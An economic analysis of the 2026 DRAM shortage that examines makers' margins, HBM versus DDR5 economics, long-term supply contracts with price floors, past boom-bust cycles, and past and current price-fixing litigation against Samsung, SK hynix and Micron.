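The price falls below normal only because of the crude assumption that makers ignore fabs already under construction. If makers counted those fabs, they would stop after ordering 10 units, and the price would settle at its normal level in year 5. The construction delay alone can therefore explain a long period of high prices, but a collapse requires another cause, such as over-optimistic forecasts, a fall in demand or makers competing to expand.

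Economists have built models with more realistic decisions. In *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), a National Research Council symposium report, the economist Ariel Pakes described one that uses firms' estimates of their profits to predict their likely investment. Pakes said that a version for semiconductors should let each firm make more than one kind of chip. This matters for memory now because a maker that builds a fab in response to high DDR5 prices may fill it with HBM.

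### Few sellers, contracts and expectations

The short-run formula treats output as given, but in a market with three large sellers, makers may not want to produce more. Suppose the industry sells 100 units, one maker sells 35 of them, and the elasticity is 0.1. If that maker adds one unit, the price falls 9.5 per cent and its own revenue falls 7 per cent. In general, a maker loses revenue by expanding whenever its market share is larger than the elasticity. Each maker therefore has a reason to add capacity cautiously, even without an agreement between them.

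New competitors are unlikely to fix the shortfall quickly. Siebert and Zulehner report that the cost of a plant of a given size rose from $500 million in 1985 to about $5 billion in 2007. The number of firms making a single generation of chips fell from about 24 in the mid-1990s to 11 in 2004. In their model, the number fell because entry costs grew faster than demand.

It is harder for a maker to hold back when a rival expands, because the price falls anyway and the maker also loses market share. I-Connect007's *Adversarial Relationship of the DRAM User and Producer Continues* reports that IC Insights made this argument in 2017, when SK hynix announced plans for more wafer capacity. IC Insights expected Samsung and Micron to add capacity in response, and prices to fall as a result. Demand is also more elastic over several years, because buyers have time to adjust, so expansion costs a maker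 less revenue than the example suggests.

The model assumes a single price, which doesn't hold when some buyers have contracts. A cloud company whose contract caps its price has less reason to cut its orders, because it doesn't pay the full increase. As contracts cover more of the output, the uncommitted part of the market gets smaller, and its price has to rise further before buyers there cut their orders enough to cover the same shortage. Burke and colleagues report that Samsung plans to commit 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity to long-term contracts.

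Expectations may matter most over a few months. In the formula, a higher price always reduces purchases, but in practice it can increase them for a while if buyers stockpile.

A week's supply is about 7.7 per cent of a quarter's demand. If buyers want 100 units for immediate use, makers have 90 and the elasticity is 0.1, the price rises to 2.9 times its original level. If buyers also try to add a week's supply to their stocks within the quarter, the multiple rises to 6.0. If they later use up that week's supply over a quarter, the multiple falls to 1.3, although people are using as much memory as before.

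Some buyers do seem to be planning ahead in this way. Some phone makers raised production plans, and TechSpot reports that data-centre operators have sometimes secured chips before they had the power or buildings to use them. Such deliveries add to the shortage now and could reduce later orders.

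## What the makers' accounts and contracts show

Higher production costs explain almost none of the rise in memory prices. Micron's revenue for March to May 2026 was 4.5 times its level a year earlier and its gross profit rose tenfold, but its cost of goods sold rose only 10 per cent, from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion (Micron, 2026).

There is little sign that Micron pushed prices up by hoarding chips. Its inventories, valued at cost, rose from $8.4 billion in August 2025 to $8.6 billion in May 2026. Micron told investors that its DRAM prices had risen by a little over 60 per cent in one quarter, which supports TrendForce's forecast of 58 to 63 per cent for that spring.

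### Phones and PCs became the best-paying customers

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. In the quarter to May 2026, Micron's phone and PC division had a gross margin of 87 per cent, against 83 per cent for its cloud division, which sells HBM as well as ordinary memory for the largest cloud companies. Operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administration, allows a longer comparison:

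| Micron division | Mar–May 2025 | Dec 2025–Feb 2026 | Mar–May 2026 | Jun–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs | 15% | 76% | 86% | 88% |
| Core data centre | 20% | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Cloud memory | 46% | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| Cars and embedded devices | 11% | 62% | 75% | 79% |

The figures for the last quarter come from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, and the others come from Micron's June results. Every Micron division sells flash storage as well as DRAM, so these margins are not for RAM alone.

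Phones and PCs went from one of Micron's least profitable markets to its most profitable in under a year, yet Micron shipped fewer chips for them. Shipments from its phone and PC division fell in the spring and again in the summer, when it was the only one of the company's four divisions to ship less, as Tom's Hardware noted. The summer quarter had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so weekly shipments fell by a larger percentage than the quarterly total.

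Micron's revenue moved the same way. In the summer of 2026, core data centre revenue rose 56 per cent from the previous quarter to $18.0 billion, while phone and PC revenue rose 14 per cent to $13.1 billion (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). Phones and PCs' share of Micron's revenue fell from 35 per cent in the spring of 2025 to 24 per cent in the summer of 2026.

Samsung and SK hynix do not publish margins by type of customer, so the evidence for them is less direct. DIGITIMES reported in July that their DDR5 margins were close to HBM levels. TrendForce estimates that, across the industry, a wafer of server modules earns more than a wafer of HBM. Both are consistent with Micron's accounts, but neither compares PC memory with server memory.

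### Does HBM pay more?

A common explanation for the shortage, that makers abandoned consumers because HBM pays more, was a fair description of 2025. Micron's cloud division had a gross margin of 58 per cent that spring, against 24 per cent for phones and PCs, and 59 per cent that summer, according to Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025).

By early 2026 conventional DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, largely because Micron had already set its HBM prices for the year. In December 2025 it announced that it had agreed the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026. Contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled the next quarter, while those HBM prices stayed the same. In September 2026 Micron said that much higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the gap between the gross margins of HBM and conventional DRAM, so HBM's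 margin was still lower.

Percentage margins can mislead here because makers are short of wafers. Suppose a conventional wafer costs $130 to make and its chips sell for $1,000. The profit is $870, a margin of 87 per cent. An HBM wafer also costs $130, plus, say, $100 for stacking and testing. To earn the same $870, its chips have to sell for $1,100, a margin of only 79 per cent. A maker could therefore accept a somewhat lower percentage margin on HBM without earning less per wafer.

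An HBM wafer holds about a third as many bits as a DDR5 wafer, so HBM would have to sell for 3.3 times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, called HBM high-priced per bit in June, but TechInsights had found the two selling at nearly the same price. TrendForce provides the most useful evidence because it compares earnings per wafer, and it estimates that server DDR5 earns more. On balance, HBM's profitability explains the decisions makers took up to late 2025 but not why they kept to them in 2026.

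### What kept chips away from phones and PCs

Micron kept making HBM as DDR5 prices rose partly because it had already sold the HBM. It had agreed to a year of deliveries, and moving those wafers to DDR5 would have meant breaking agreements with the customers it most wanted to keep.

Mehrotra also said Micron chooses to keep its share of the HBM market close to its share of the whole DRAM market, partly because HBM uses so many wafers. Under this rule, Micron limits its HBM output even when HBM is very profitable, and maintains it when HBM is less so. On a later call, recorded in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call* (2026), the analyst Ben Reitzes asked whether the company was tempted to make more conventional DRAM, now that Apple seemed willing to pay full price for it. Micron's executives repeated the rule and added that nearly 40 per cent of revenue came from outside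 data centres, a spread they wanted to keep.

Cutting back on HBM in 2026 would have put Micron's future orders at risk, which gives it a reason to accept lower HBM profits for a year. By September it had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM supply and was working with Nvidia on a custom version of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

None of this explains why Micron sent so much ordinary DDR5 to servers. Its core data centre division made slightly less on each dollar of sales than its phone and PC business did. The size of data centre demand helps explain it. Micron expected data centres to account for more than half of the industry's memory demand, measured in bits, for the first time in 2026. Phone and PC makers were also selling fewer devices, so some of the fall in memory shipments to them was their own choice.

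A less obvious reason is that phone and PC makers buy only slightly more memory when its price falls. A memory maker loses revenue by expanding supply when its market share is larger than the price elasticity of demand. If Micron supplies a fifth of the memory for phones and PCs, and the elasticity is 0.15, sending those customers more chips would reduce its revenue from them. The high margin on phone and PC memory exists only while supply is short, so it is a poor guide to what Micron would earn by supplying more.

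### Crucial and the module brands

Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand, because of its 2025 profit margins. In the summer before the announcement, its operating margin was 29 per cent on memory for phones and PCs and 48 per cent on cloud memory. By the first full quarter after Crucial's shipments ended in February 2026, the margin on phones and PCs had risen to 86 per cent, above the 78 per cent on cloud memory, but Micron did not reopen the brand.

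Micron said it was closing Crucial to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets. That reason doesn't depend on margins, so the reversal in margins gave Micron no reason to change course. Closing Crucial also fits Moore's remark that Micron wanted customers to accept fewer memory sizes, since a retail brand needs many different kits to suit different PCs.

Ending Crucial moved Micron's chips from shops to other buyers without reducing the world's supply. If Micron counted Crucial in its phone and PC division, the closure may explain some of that division's fall in shipments in the spring, but not the further fall in the summer. Crucial had gone by then, so the 88 per cent margin that Tom's Hardware called a margin on consumer memory comes from sales to phone and PC manufacturers, and does not measure what anyone earns on RAM kits sold in shops.

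The evidence on other module brands is thinner and comes from the trade press. In 2026, DIGITIMES ran a headline about supply shrinking by up to 50 per cent. Total DRAM shipments were growing, so a cut that large can only apply to some buyers. TrendForce reported in July that makers were still delivering the volumes they had promised module brands for 2026, which suggests that at least the larger brands had some protection until the end of the year.

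Smaller brands are badly placed to get more memory. SK hynix makes small customers pay in cash or put up collateral, and the contracts that now secure supply require far larger sums in advance.

### What a long-term agreement commits each side to

Micron calls its version a strategic customer agreement. By June 2026 it had signed 16: four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry. They covered about 20 per cent of its expected DRAM volume and a third of its flash volume over the life of the contracts.

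Micron's agreements with customers outside the car industry typically run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, while its car industry agreements generally last three. Each year the customer has to buy a set volume on "take-or-pay" terms, which means paying for the chips whether or not it needs them. Micron has to supply the chips even if another buyer would pay more.

The largest agreements set a ceiling and a floor for the price of existing products. The ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron has not published the floor, but on the June call the analyst Krish Sankar estimated it might be about $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module that then sold for $1,500. On those figures, a customer would pay $1,500 if the market price rose to $2,000, $1,000 if it fell to $1,000, and $700 if it fell to $400.

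The ceiling soon became valuable. If TrendForce's figures for the second half of 2026 are right, by the end of the year a customer still paying the second-quarter price will be paying 20 to 26 per cent less than the going rate.

Some agreements instead fix the price, and others guarantee only the supply and leave the price to the market. The price limits exclude products that don't exist yet, such as DDR6, and Micron expects to negotiate a premium for them. A ceiling on today's DDR5 will therefore protect a cloud company less each year as the company moves to newer memory.

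Customers also backed the first 16 agreements with $22 billion in guarantees, about $18 billion of it in cash deposits and the rest in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. S&P Global (2026) describes the deposits as unrestricted, so Micron can spend the cash. Micron returns the money mostly in the second half of the contract. Fortune (2026) reported that customers who abandon their contracts lose their deposits. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, was vaguer when an analyst asked what the cash was for, calling it a sign of shared commitment.

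If Fortune is right, the deposit discourages customers from leaving but doesn't prevent it. The $22 billion is 22 per cent of the roughly $100 billion minimum that customers owe under the agreements. If the market price fell more than 22 per cent below the floor, a customer could save money by giving up its deposit and buying elsewhere, unless Micron sued for the rest. The deterrent weakens as Micron pays the deposits back.

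More customers signed over the summer:

| Micron's agreements | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number signed | 16 | 26 |
| Share of expected revenue | About 25% | More than 35% |
| Minimum revenue under the contracts | About $100bn | About $150bn |
| Deposits and other guarantees | $22bn | $32bn |

The customers in the announcements on Micron's *Latest News* (2026) include General Motors, Ford and several car-parts suppliers. Micron also announced a deal with the AI company Anthropic that combines memory supply with an investment by Micron. Some agreements now extend into 2031. Micron says any talks over new prices start from the higher market prices of late 2026, so later customers probably got higher price ceilings than the first ones.

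About three-quarters of the revenue under the 26 agreements has set pricing terms. That is roughly 26 per cent of Micron's expected revenue, well below the company's target of about 40 per cent at fixed or capped prices. Customers have committed to over 75 per cent of its 2027 output, but this presumably includes ordinary yearly deals and HBM orders.

The other makers seem to be making commitments at least as large. Samsung plans to commit 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity, and TrendForce estimates that price ceilings cover nearly half of all purchases.

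### How far prices could fall before the floor applies

Micron says that the floor guarantees a higher gross margin than it earned at the peak of any past boom. Current margins are so high that prices could still fall very far before reaching the floor.

At a gross margin of 87 per cent, production costs are 13 per cent of the price, so the price is 7.7 times the cost. At 61 per cent, about the level of Micron's past peaks, the price is 2.6 times the cost. A fall from one to the other would cut the price by two-thirds. In general:

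floor as a share of today's price = (1 − today's margin) ÷ (1 − margin at the floor)

| Gross margin at the floor | Floor as a share of today's price | Fall before the floor applies |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 33% | 67% |
| 65% | 37% | 63% |
| 70% | 43% | 57% |
| 75% | 52% | 48% |
| 80% | 65% | 35% |

The actual floor is higher than the figure in the first row. Sankar put the past peak margin at about 62 per cent, and Mehrotra replied that margins at the floor would be "well beyond" that. Sankar's $700 estimate is 47 per cent of the $1,500 price. If the margin is 87 per cent at $1,500, it would be about 72 per cent at $700.

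Micron's figures allow a rough check. In the quarter to May it sold $31.3 billion of DRAM and $9.9 billion of flash. A fifth of the DRAM sales and a third of the flash sales come to $9.6 billion a quarter, or $172 billion over the 18 quarters from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. The minimum under the contracts is about $100 billion, which would put the average floor at 58 per cent of the spring price.

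That assumes the volumes stay the same. If they grow by 20 per cent a year, roughly in line with Micron's output, the chips would bring in $267 billion at spring prices, and the floor would drop to 37 per cent of the spring price. But Micron's overall margin that quarter was 85 per cent, and with the same costs, a 37 per cent floor would leave a margin of only 59 per cent, which contradicts what Mehrotra said. The floor has to be at least 40 per cent of the spring price to match the old peak margin.

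So the average floor is probably between 40 and 58 per cent of spring 2026 prices, a range that includes Sankar's guess. The estimate is crude, partly because the $100 billion leaves out two of the 16 agreements. On this estimate, prices could fall by 42 to 60 per cent from their spring level before reaching the floor. From the higher prices that TrendForce expected by the end of 2026, they could fall by 53 to 71 per cent.

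If memory prices fell to Sankar's floor and shop prices fell in proportion, the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit would go from about $435 to just over $200, still nearly three times its price before the shortage. The contracts don't stop shop prices from falling further, because the floor binds only the customers who signed.

### What the contracts do to everyone else's price

Take-or-pay terms could slow a fall if AI demand weakens. Suppose makers produce 100 units, data centres buy 50 and other buyers take the other 50. Data centres then find they need only 40. Without contracts, the spare 10 units go on sale to everyone else, and at an elasticity of 0.15 the price has to drop by 70 per cent before other buyers take them all. Contracts change how many units reach those buyers:

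| Units data centres have to buy | Units left for others | Price for others, as a share of the old price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 60 | 30% |
| 45 | 55 | 53% |
| 50 | 50 | 100% |

In the last row the price doesn't move, even though a tenth of all the memory sits unused in the data centres' stores. This can't last indefinitely. If the cloud companies resell the chips they don't need, 60 units reach other buyers and the price falls by the full 70 per cent. If they keep the chips, they will order less when the contracts end.

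During a shortage, the contracts raise the price for buyers who don't have one. In the earlier example, where data centres had secured half of what everyone wanted, a 10 per cent shortage raised the price for the remaining buyers to 4.4 times its old level. At 70 per cent coverage, the top of Samsung's planned range, the same shortage would leave the remaining buyers with two-thirds of what they want, and the same formula gives a price 15 times as high. The real figure would be lower, because many of them would give up before paying that much, but small PC makers and module brands would still face much larger price swings, both up and down, than cloud companies.

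Contracts may also help end the shortage. Micron says the agreements make it more confident about investing in new capacity, because customers will have to pay for a set amount of the output. But the effect is limited because the five-year agreements typically end in 2030, the same year Micron's first New York factory is due to produce its first wafers.

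## Earlier booms and busts, and the price-fixing cases

Makers want price floors because memory prices have collapsed after past booms. In the four main cycles since the mid-1990s, prices fell 64 to about 90 per cent from their peaks. Critics point out that several makers have admitted fixing prices before.

### Four earlier cycles

The last two rows of the table use contract prices for the benchmark 8-gigabit DDR4 chip. The first two rows are less exact because they use rounded prices for the standard chips of their day.

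| Boom | Rise | Fall from the peak | Average fall per month | What turned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | Price per bit roughly flat for three years instead of falling | About 80% in a year | 13% | Supply |
| 2000 | Roughly doubled in a few months | About 90% in 16 months | 13% | Demand |
| 2016–18 | 2.8 times in 27 months | 64% in 10 months | 10% | Demand |
| 2020–21 | 1.4 times in 7 months | 68% in 24 months | 5% | Demand |

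In the early 1990s PC makers were putting more memory in each machine, and they expected Windows 95 to need even more. Chipmakers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built fabs to supply them. The new output arrived just as buyers found they had ordered too much, and the price of a 16-megabit chip fell from around $50 at the end of 1995 to around $10 a year later. PC sales were still growing in 1996, so the price fell mainly because of extra supply. Of the four cycles, this one is closest to the cobweb model, in which chipmakers keep ordering capacity after they have ordered enough.

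The boom of 2000 was short. PC sales surged at the end of the dot-com bubble and then fell in 2001, and global DRAM revenue dropped by about 60 per cent in a year.

The 2016–18 boom had more in common with the present one. Phones and cloud servers needed more memory, and makers had added little capacity after a weak 2015. The benchmark chip rose from $2.90 in June 2016 to $8.19 in September 2018. Then cloud companies that had overstocked cut their orders, while capacity that makers had ordered during the boom was still arriving. By July 2019 the chip's price had fallen back to $2.94.

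The current rise is far larger than any earlier one in the table. The same chip's price rose about 20-fold in the two years to October 2026, to $27.50. If it now fell by 64 to 68 per cent, as it did in the last two busts, it would cost $9 to $10, still more than at its 2018 peak. DDR4 is an awkward benchmark because makers are phasing it out.

### The glut of 2022–23

The pandemic boom was mild, but the bust that followed had much larger consequences. People working and studying at home bought PCs, and manufacturers stocked up on memory because they feared a general chip shortage. The price of the benchmark chip rose from $2.85 at the end of 2020 to $4.10 in the summer of 2021. PC sales then fell by about a sixth in 2022 and a seventh in 2023. Phone sales also fell, and cloud companies slowed their buying.

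Memory orders fell by much more than device sales because device makers were using up their stocks. Suppose a PC maker normally sells 100 machines a quarter and keeps ten weeks' supply of memory. Its sales fall by 16 per cent to 84, and it decides to keep only six weeks' supply. It can take memory for about 38 machines out of stock that quarter, so it orders enough for only 46, which is 54 per cent less than usual.

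The benchmark chip's price fell by about half in seven months, from $2.85 in September 2022 to $1.45 in April 2023. It reached its low of $1.30 in September 2023.

All three big makers lost billions of dollars on chips. Micron's revenue halved to $15.5 billion in its financial year to August 2023, and its net loss was $5.8 billion. Its gross margin was negative, meaning it sold memory for less than it cost to make. SK hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023 (about $6 billion), and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won.

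SK hynix and Micron responded to the slump by announcing production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed on 7 April 2023, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026). By that summer Micron was starting nearly 30 per cent fewer wafers than before the slump.

The cuts in investment lasted longer. SK hynix said it would spend less than half as much in 2023 as in 2022, and Micron's capital spending fell from about $12 billion to $7 billion. But Samsung's total spending stayed at about 53 trillion won, although that includes factories for processors and screens. A maker can restart an idle line within months, but it needs a year or more to order and install machines it had decided not to buy, and longer if it also postponed the building to house them.

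A small cut in investment that looked harmless in 2023 could account for much of the price rise by 2026. In the earlier example, makers had 90 units for buyers who wanted 100. Data centres took their full 50, and the price for everyone else rose to 4.4 times its old level. Suppose makers would normally have added 4 per cent to capacity each year, but had skipped two years. If they had kept investing, they would have had 97.3 units. Other buyers would have got 47.3 instead of 40, and their price would have risen to only 1.4 times its old level. The 4 per cent figure is an assumption.

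AI demand was just as necessary to the result. If data centres in the same example had wanted 40 units instead of 50, everyone else would have got all the memory they wanted, even after the investment cuts. In the actual market, makers still had too much memory in late 2024, more than a year after the cuts, and prices were falling again. Weak investment in 2023 had left the industry with little spare capacity, and prices rose sharply when AI orders used it up.

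### How far the past is a guide

Four cycles are too few to support a rule about timing. The busts lasted from ten months to two years, and some were milder than the price falls suggest. Chips in the 1990s normally got much cheaper every year as technology improved, so part of the 80 per cent fall in 1996 would have happened without a glut.

The slower price falls in the two later cycles might mean that a few large makers cut output sooner than many small ones would. They might also be an effect of the data, since contract prices move more slowly than spot prices. There are far fewer makers than in the mid-1990s, although CXMT's growth is starting to reverse that a little.

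The buyers have changed too. Earlier busts began when PC and phone makers cut orders because their customers had stopped buying. A few cloud companies now take much of the output, and they respond more to expected AI revenue than to the price of memory. They could keep buying through a recession in which consumers stop replacing their laptops, but if three or four of them changed their plans, a large part of demand could disappear within a quarter or two.

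Earlier booms also lacked contracts on today's scale. Prices could fall 42 to 60 per cent from their spring 2026 level before reaching Micron's average floor, and all four falls in the table were deeper than that. A bust of the usual size would therefore take the market price below the floor, and past cycles offer little evidence on whether customers would keep paying above the market price.

Burke and colleagues think the contracts are meant to eliminate the low point of the cycle, when consumers get cheap memory. Samsung came close to saying so when it told investors that more long-term business should "significantly enhance the stability and visibility of our business". After the losses of 2023, any of the three makers would want that stability without consulting the others. But the critics are right about the aim, because stability for Samsung means fewer bargains for its customers.

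### The cartel of 1998–2002

The older cartel is a matter of criminal record. According to TrendForce's *New DRAM Price-Fixing Case Against Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron* (2026), memory makers fixed the prices they charged Dell, HP, Compaq, IBM, Gateway and Apple between 1998 and 2002. The US Justice Department began a criminal investigation in June 2002. Its outcome for the main companies was:

| Company | Outcome |
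|---|---|
| Samsung | Guilty plea, $300 million fine |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | Guilty plea, $185 million fine |
| Infineon (Germany) | Guilty plea, $160 million fine |
| Elpida (Japan) | Guilty plea, $84 million fine |
| Micron | Amnesty in return for cooperating |

Samsung's fine was then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in US history, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005). The State of Delaware's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006) reports that twelve individuals had pleaded guilty to price-fixing by July 2006.

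Infineon employees served four to six months in jail and paid $250,000 each, the Department of Justice reported. Micron's amnesty did not protect Alfred Censullo, one of its regional sales managers, from punishment for withholding and altering documents that a grand jury had demanded. He admitted doing so and served six months of home detention.

Delaware and 33 other states brought civil claims against seven memory makers, including Micron, in July 2006. The law firm Hagens Berman filed a class action in 2002 that ended in a $345 million settlement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

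This history makes it reasonable to suspect DRAM makers of colluding again, but it also shows that prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Samsung admitted to a conspiracy that ran from April 1999 to June 2002, and DRAM prices fell by about 90 per cent in the middle of it. Prosecutors proved the case with guilty pleas and cooperating insiders, and nobody has produced comparable evidence about the present shortage.

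### Why courts rejected the 2016–18 claims

The next boom led to new lawsuits. In April 2018 buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in California, accusing them of restricting DRAM supply to raise prices. The three had about 96 per cent of world supply in 2017, according to the complaint cited in Caixin Global's *Chipmakers Micron, Hynix Confirm Probe by Chinese Regulator* (2018). PhoneArena's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix accused of manipulating the price of DRAM chips*, which covers a related suit, reports that prices rose by more than 130 per cent over 2016 and 2017.

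Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it allows three companies to watch each other and separately reach the same decision, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Buyers who sue without direct evidence of an agreement must show "plus factors", facts that would be hard to explain unless the companies had agreed.

A federal district court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal in March 2022. According to JD Supra's *This Week at the Ninth*, the judges accepted that the earlier convictions supported the buyers' theory but found that the makers' conduct was also consistent with competitors "reacting to the same market pressures". The court declined to rehear the case that May, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against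 Chipmakers* (2022) from O'Melveny, the law firm that defended Samsung. A separate group who had bought directly from the makers then dropped their own appeal, according to O'Melveny's *Making History*.

The courts ruled that the buyers had not alleged enough for the case to proceed, so the makers did not have to hand over their internal messages. The courts never decided whether the makers had colluded.

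China's new market regulator investigated the same boom, opening an inquiry into the three makers in 2018. It was the regulator's first major antitrust case since its creation that March. Later that year Wu Zhenguo, the head of its anti-monopoly bureau, said it had found "massive evidence", according to Silicon UK's *China Finds ‘Massive Evidence’ Of DRAM Price-Fixing*. The regulator does not appear to have published that evidence or announced a fine, so Wu's claim deserves little weight. China also had an interest in lower prices and weaker foreign makers, because it was using about a fifth of the world's DRAM at the time and trying to build its own memory industry.

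### The suit filed in 2026

On 25 June 2026, 14 consumers and three small PC businesses sued the same three makers in California. The plaintiffs accuse the makers of cutting the supply of conventional DRAM "contrary to all economic and business logic" (quoted in MLex, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices*, 2026). Federal courts had twice declined to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts (James, *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, 2026). The new element in this case is HBM, which the plaintiffs describe as a way of taking conventional DRAM off the market.

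The makers called the suit a "repackaged version" of the one that failed in 2022, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Judge Noël Wise disagreed in November and let it proceed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the buyers' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not mean that she found collusion. LitNews gives her view of each part of the case:

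| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| The makers cut production from late 2022 | Similar enough conduct, despite Samsung's later start |
| They moved capacity to HBM | Not enough by itself, since HBM was more profitable at the time |
| They locked in HBM contracts, while Samsung and SK hynix refused long-term deals to big buyers of conventional DRAM | Suggests an agreement |
| Micron closed Crucial | Suggests an agreement |
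| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided to leave DDR4 in the same quarter | Suggests an agreement |
| All three began asking customers near-identical questions in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| They left DDR3 | Set aside, because Micron kept making it |
| They made similar statements to investors and met at conferences | No help to the buyers |

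Several of these allegations look weaker beside evidence that the judge could not consider. Micron's closure of Crucial moved chips to customers who were more profitable in late 2025, without reducing total supply. The production cuts of 2022 and 2023 also made sense for each maker acting alone. Micron had months of unsold stock and was losing money on what it sold. Samsung announced its cut later than the others, on the day it reported a 96 per cent fall in quarterly profit, which is a simple explanation for the timing.

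Refusing long-term deals also made sense for a seller who expected higher prices next quarter. The refusals did not last, at least for the largest customers. Burke and colleagues report that by the summer of 2026 Samsung had signed agreements with five big data-centre customers and was close to signing five more.

The judge also counted the makers' failure to expand at record prices as something "no reasonable firm" would do without a prior agreement. But in a market with few sellers, firms may have reason to hold back without one. Demand in 2026 responded so little to price that each of the three makers would have lost revenue by expanding, with or without an agreement. That reason to hold back gets weaker over several years.

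The makers' decision to leave the DDR4 market is harder to judge. The price of the benchmark chip fell 36 per cent between July and November 2024, which gave each maker a reason to leave. The makers also say they feared Chinese competition, but the judge gave this no weight because it was not in the complaint.

Makers kept leaving DDR4 even after it became more expensive than DDR5. In October 2026 DDR4 cost about 6 per cent more per gigabit, but makers sell the output of whole wafers. A DDR5 wafer brings in more money than a DDR4 wafer if it holds over 6 per cent more bits, and moving up a single process node can add 30 per cent. Leaving DDR4 could therefore still pay, even at $27.50 a chip. This does not explain why three companies decided to leave within the same three months.

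The customer questionnaires are the buyers' best evidence. In them, the makers asked customers how they planned to use the DRAM they were ordering, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026). Judge Wise doubted that AI demand could explain the questionnaires, because the AI boom had begun years earlier. But hoarding was a new problem, and any maker short of chips would want to know which orders were real. That explains the timing and subject of the questions, but not why three competitors would use nearly the same words, unless customers passed the forms around or the makers shared them.

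TechSpot also reports that all three makers pleaded guilty in the earlier cartel case, but Micron did not. Hsiao (2026), in *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*, describes a separate criminal inquiry, with raids in July over alleged price-fixing of the small chips that connect processors to memory. Rambus, Montage, and Renesas supply parts used alongside DRAM, so the raids are not evidence about the companies that make DRAM.

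### Shortage or restraint?

A shortage of capacity and an agreement to hold back supply should leave different traces:

| Evidence | If capacity is short | If makers are jointly holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Factory use | Fabs run at full capacity | Lines stand idle, or makers divert wafers to products that need more silicon |
| Makers' stocks | Low or steady | Rising, unless makers start fewer wafers |
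| Investment | Each maker builds as fast as it can | Each builds less than it would choose alone |
| Public statements | Makers talk about limits and expansion | Makers talk about discipline and stable market shares |

SK hynix is running its fabs at full capacity, which favours the shortage explanation. By contrast, when makers were holding back output in 2023, Micron cut its wafer starts sharply.

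Full fabs do not rule out the charge about HBM, because makers could keep every machine busy and still reduce the supply of ordinary memory by making more HBM. But conventional DRAM output still grew by roughly a fifth in 2026, and by July Samsung and SK hynix were shifting flexible capacity back towards DDR5, which does not fit such a plan well. Makers also supplied a lot of conventional DRAM for servers, which they would not have done if they had agreed to restrict it across the whole market.

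Inventory levels also fit a shortage, at least at Micron. Its $8.6 billion of inventory in May 2026 was worth about 122 days of production costs. Chips take about 150 days to make, so if costs build up evenly over that time, unfinished chips alone account for about 75 of the 122 days. The rest covers materials, spare parts and finished products. In early 2023, during the glut, Micron reported 235 days of inventory, excluding the effect of write-downs.

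The critics' strongest argument is about investment. The makers point to new plants, which a company trying to restrict supply would have little reason to build, as Chosun Biz argues in TrendForce's summary. *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) reports that Samsung, SK hynix and South Korea's president announced the country's biggest-ever chip expansion. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes a rally in memory shares that stalled in July because some investors feared the makers were building too much.

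But these plans came more than a year after prices began to rise, and the Korean announcement followed the lawsuit by only a few days. The plans also don't show how much each maker would have built if it had expected no restraint from the others. The plant delays cited in the complaint are also ambiguous, because the 2024 glut gave makers an ordinary reason to postpone fabs, but a cartel would have wanted the same delays.

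Public statements are even less useful for telling the explanations apart. SK hynix's chief executive has warned of the "worst" shortage in the industry's history, according to CSIS. The warning could be an honest forecast, but it also encourages customers to sign long contracts. Micron openly tries to keep its share of the HBM market close to its share of the overall DRAM market. A cartel might divide a market that way, but a company might also choose that target to avoid depending on one product.

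Nine industry associations representing electronics companies had asked Washington for help, including measures to direct more of the existing supply to consumer products. CSIS reports that all three makers argued against US government intervention, which they said could "distort" the market, and against letting in Chinese memory. Companies have a right to lobby, and a maker can oppose new competitors without colluding. Still, the makers can hardly call themselves helpless victims of a shortage while opposing one of the few quick sources of extra supply.

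Changes in market share are weak evidence against the cartel theory. Cartels often try to keep their members' shares stable, because a member that gains share is probably cheating. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, however, SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell by 14 percentage points and Samsung's rose by 5. The evidence is weak because revenue shares also change when one company sells more HBM at prices set a year earlier. CXMT's share more than doubled over the same period. A company outside a cartel would be expected to expand while the members held back supply, but CXMT was also growing from a small base and had been adding capacity before prices rose.

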